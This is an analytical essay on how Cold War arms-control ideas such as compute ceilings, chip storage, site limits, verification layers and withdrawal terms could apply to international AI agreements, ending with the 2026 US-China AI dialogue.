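Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that this requirement halves about every eight months, so training becomes nearly three times as efficient each year. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency gains of about 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. A gain of six times a year, just above that range, serves as a fast case.

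If a model needs 10²⁴ operations today, an equally capable one will need the following amounts later:

| Gain in efficiency per year | After one year | After two years | After five years | Time until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.5 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 5.1 × 10²² | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |

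If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, it drops to one-ninth after two years. If it falls by a factor of 6, it drops to one thirty-sixth. At the slower rate, a model that takes nine times the permitted amount of computing today would become legal in two years. Once training the equivalent of today's largest permitted model took only 10²² operations, the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could do it in two weeks without seeking approval.

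These figures depend on progress continuing at its past rate. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and skills such as breaking into networks may follow a different trend. An agreement might also slow progress by leaving researchers less computing power for experiments, and the research limits that Scher and colleagues want would slow it further.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts regularly revise the ceiling, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less computing than before. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's computing thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. Rival states would find such revisions harder. To hold capability constant for two years, a panel would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²³ at the 3-fold annual rate, and each reduction would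 restrict more companies and universities. If the panel worked by consensus, like the CFE's consultative group, any member could block a reduction by doing nothing.

Even a falling ceiling would miss some progress. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that reasoning models can gain abilities by using more computing while they run, with no new training. Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, still considers training compute defensible to monitor for now, because a large run needs a lot of chips and power and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

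### Limits by site

The CFE's zones kept tanks away from the border, so the defender gained time while an attacker brought them forward. With AI, distance gives the defender almost no extra time. A signal crosses 10,000 km of optical fibre in about a twentieth of a second, so a data centre in Siberia can support a cyberattack on Germany nearly as well as one in Poland. The weapons that the Soviet Union moved beyond the Urals would have taken time to bring back, but chips moved to a country outside an AI agreement would be useful to their owner as soon as someone switched them on.

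The user of AI chips need not own them. On 16 November 2026 the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Suppose a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from an American owner. The 1990 treaty's rule, which counted each weapon against its owner, would count the chips against the United States, while the territorial ceilings of 1999 would count them against Malaysia. Only a rule based on use would count them against China, but customers can change from one hour to the next. Daley mentions that a developer could also divide a single run among several firms or countries, and inspectors would then have to establish that the parts belonged together.

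Limits on individual sites could still help in other ways. Inspectors can watch a few large, declared data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. Training also depends on chips exchanging data quickly, so a cap on the number connected at one site would make a very large run slower and harder, at least until developers learned to train well across distant sites. An attacker who only wants to run copies of a finished model doesn't need those fast connections and could spread the copies over many small sites. Site limits would therefore do more against a breakout than against a sudden strike, whereas the CFE's zones did more against a sudden strike.

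### Chips in storage

Governments could apply the CFE's storage rule to chips by having inspectors seal them and requiring notice before anyone used them. An idle chip draws no power, so inspectors could check the seals and the electricity supply without learning anything about the models its owner had trained.

The warning time would depend on where the chips were. If they stayed in their racks, with power and cooling connected, technicians could probably have them running within a day of breaking the seals. If the owner had moved them to a warehouse, it would also need somewhere to install them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The quickest plan for a one-gigawatt data centre allows 12 months. A storage rule might therefore give several months'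 warning if the parties also had to declare empty data centres. Without that requirement, a country could prepare the building before breaking the seals. Storing chips apart from their networking equipment would add some delay, much as the Soviet promise not to store tanks and guns in complete sets did.

The main objection to storing AI chips is the cost. Russia could take tanks out of storage after decades and send them to Ukraine, but an AI chip loses much of its value within a few years as better ones appear. Most chips also belong to companies that borrowed or raised money to buy them and need to earn it back. Governments would probably have to pay the owners or accept that the owners would store mainly their oldest chips.

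### A cap on one country's share

The CFE's one-third rule kept the Soviet Union from using its alliance's entire allowance. In AI, the United States and China are well ahead of other countries. If neither could hold more than a third of all permitted chips, at least a third would have to be elsewhere. Many of those chips would probably be in countries friendly to the United States, and American companies could rent them. China would then have good reason to ask for a rule that counted rented chips, or for an additional limit on each alliance, like the one in the 1990 treaty.

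The leading country is also unlikely to agree to a cap on its share. Daley notes that a leader that expects a large lead to become permanent has little reason to give even advance warning of its training runs, and a cap would be a considerably larger concession. The Soviet Union accepted such a cap as its alliance fell apart, and neither the United States nor China is in a comparable position.

### How growing computing power shortens the warning

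Even if both countries stopped improving their models, either could restart in secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time the other would have to respond. In the paper's scenario, a leader and a follower agree to a 36-month pause, during which safety research continues and both keep adding chips. The follower is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, because most of its progress at first comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as the gap closes.

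Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore catches up faster, even though neither side's models have changed. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later.

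Whether cheating pays depends on the chance of discovery within that time. Gan gives each possible outcome a value, which combines the risk of catastrophe, the cost of development and each country's share of strategic control:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep to the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

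If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries are back in the race with a value of 1.0. Let p be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating is then no better than complying when:

2.5 = 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

This gives a p of about 32 per cent. If inspections detect a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383, so halving the available time doubles the required detection rate.

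Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend at most that much on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 per unit of the monitoring rate m, which limits m to 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 a month. At that rate, the two countries need 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

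| Case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both sides do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

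Each row changes one part of the baseline, so the gains in the second and third rows cannot be added together. The model reaches the end of its range at 31.8 months. By then, so little of the pause is left that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values and the monitoring cost for illustration and fixed the leader's own time to respond at 12 months. If that time also shrinks as computing grows, the baseline date can fall to 12.4 months. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader for a while is a decisive gain, although in the simulation a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. Deterrence in this sense is also rather weak, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. The general result, that growing computing power shortens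 the time to respond, is more dependable than any of the dates.

The CFE could fix its notice period permanently at 42 days because tanks did not get faster every year. A notice period for AI would have to grow, or detection would have to speed up, for as long as both sides kept adding chips. But the catch-up time in Gan's model shrinks only because the stock of chips keeps growing. If an agreement froze that stock, as the CFE froze stocks of tanks, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, provided that neither side had hidden chips and research on algorithms had really stopped.

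Equality is more of a problem in an AI agreement, although the CFE's negotiators treated equal forces as a source of stability. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between two such countries could at least begin at half the baseline cost. An equal ceiling on chips could therefore stop the response time from shrinking but still leave both sides with less time from the start.

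### Checking compliance

Gan's model depends on the cost of monitoring, and nobody yet knows what good monitoring of AI would cost. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the task into confirming that declared computing does what its owner claims and making sure that nobody has undeclared data centres. The CFE similarly separated inspections of declared sites from challenge inspections. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others.

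| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a need for separate trusted computers |
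| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could introduce the three layers that rely on people fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They considered only activities that use thousands of chips for several months. As algorithms improve, more of the dangerous work may fit on smaller clusters and fall outside such a system.

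Daley raises a different objection, that better monitoring also reveals more secrets. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector may want to know how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same facts show how fast a country could mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks lie. Even narrow reports can reveal a lot if an analyst combines them with satellite pictures and records of hiring and electricity use, and AI makes such analysis easier. A government also has to consider what a rival might learn from stored data in a few years, with better tools.

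He describes a cycle that could follow, in which a government that fears spying restricts access and leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand stricter inspections, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not settle which number was right, because the answer depended on how much doubt each government would accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

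To make the cycle less likely, Daley wants monitoring equipment that separates proof of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country see what the equipment collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile state. He also suggests that American and Chinese specialists test the methods together before their governments take fixed positions.

In Daley's own, modest example of an agreement, the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but they could make the run as large as they liked. Daley calls such warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" and does not argue against caps. He thinks warning is useful because it reduces the danger of surprise and might be acceptable to two countries that intend to keep competing. The CFE used both caps and warning. A rule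 based only on warning would only partly avoid the problem of a loosening ceiling, since a fixed threshold for declaring runs would also miss more of them each year. It would also help only if the warning came early because, as Daley observes, discovering a model after its developer has finished and copied it gives the other side information but no time to respond.

### How an agreement would end

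The CFE had no end date, and a party could leave on 150 days' notice. A permanent limit is harder to justify for AI, because governments might learn to develop it safely and would want its benefits. Finke, in a paper for a July 2026 workshop, looked for a model in arms control and environmental treaties. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied member could leave, and none set out the conditions under which the parties could consider the job done.

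Finke recommends that an agreement on training compute run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limits for another two years or let them lapse. Finke concedes that, with a fixed end date, developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, so the agreement might have to restrict those preparations too.

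A ceiling would also become much less restrictive over five years, even if nobody raised it. At the 3-fold annual rate, developers could by then get 243 times as much out of the same computing. Finke accepts that a limit on training compute would not halt progress, so the organisation would have to judge whether safety research had kept up with the improving models.

A member could withdraw earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke based this period on the fastest construction of a data centre, so that if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members would be free to respond before it finished building. The CFE's longer notice period gave the remaining parties time to prepare for a member's departure. A shorter period suits members worried about outsiders, but it also helps a member that wants to leave and race. Finke would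 omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments have not agreed to any of these arrangements. Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's later state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

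In a speech in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to use their new AI dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Trump was due to meet Xi (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

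The two presidents met there on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". According to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two versions are compatible, but no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

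This understanding covers how armed forces use AI but does not limit how much of it they may have. Nobody has defined a major military action, just as nobody defined an offensive capability in 1989, but this time no negotiators are working on numbers that would give the phrase a meaning. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An inspector would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

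The incident channel is the closest equivalent to the CFE's exchange of notices. Its announced purpose is to warn of serious incidents, but the CFE also required notice of routine steps, such as removing tanks from a depot. Neither government has announced a duty to declare training runs or the location of its chips.

After the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "reasonable regulations" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But he has also said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Bessent said the understanding with China did not affect the race for better AI, in which the United States "must stay ahead". The current limits on China's access to advanced chips are American export rules, which Washington imposed alone and can tighten or relax without Beijing's agreement.
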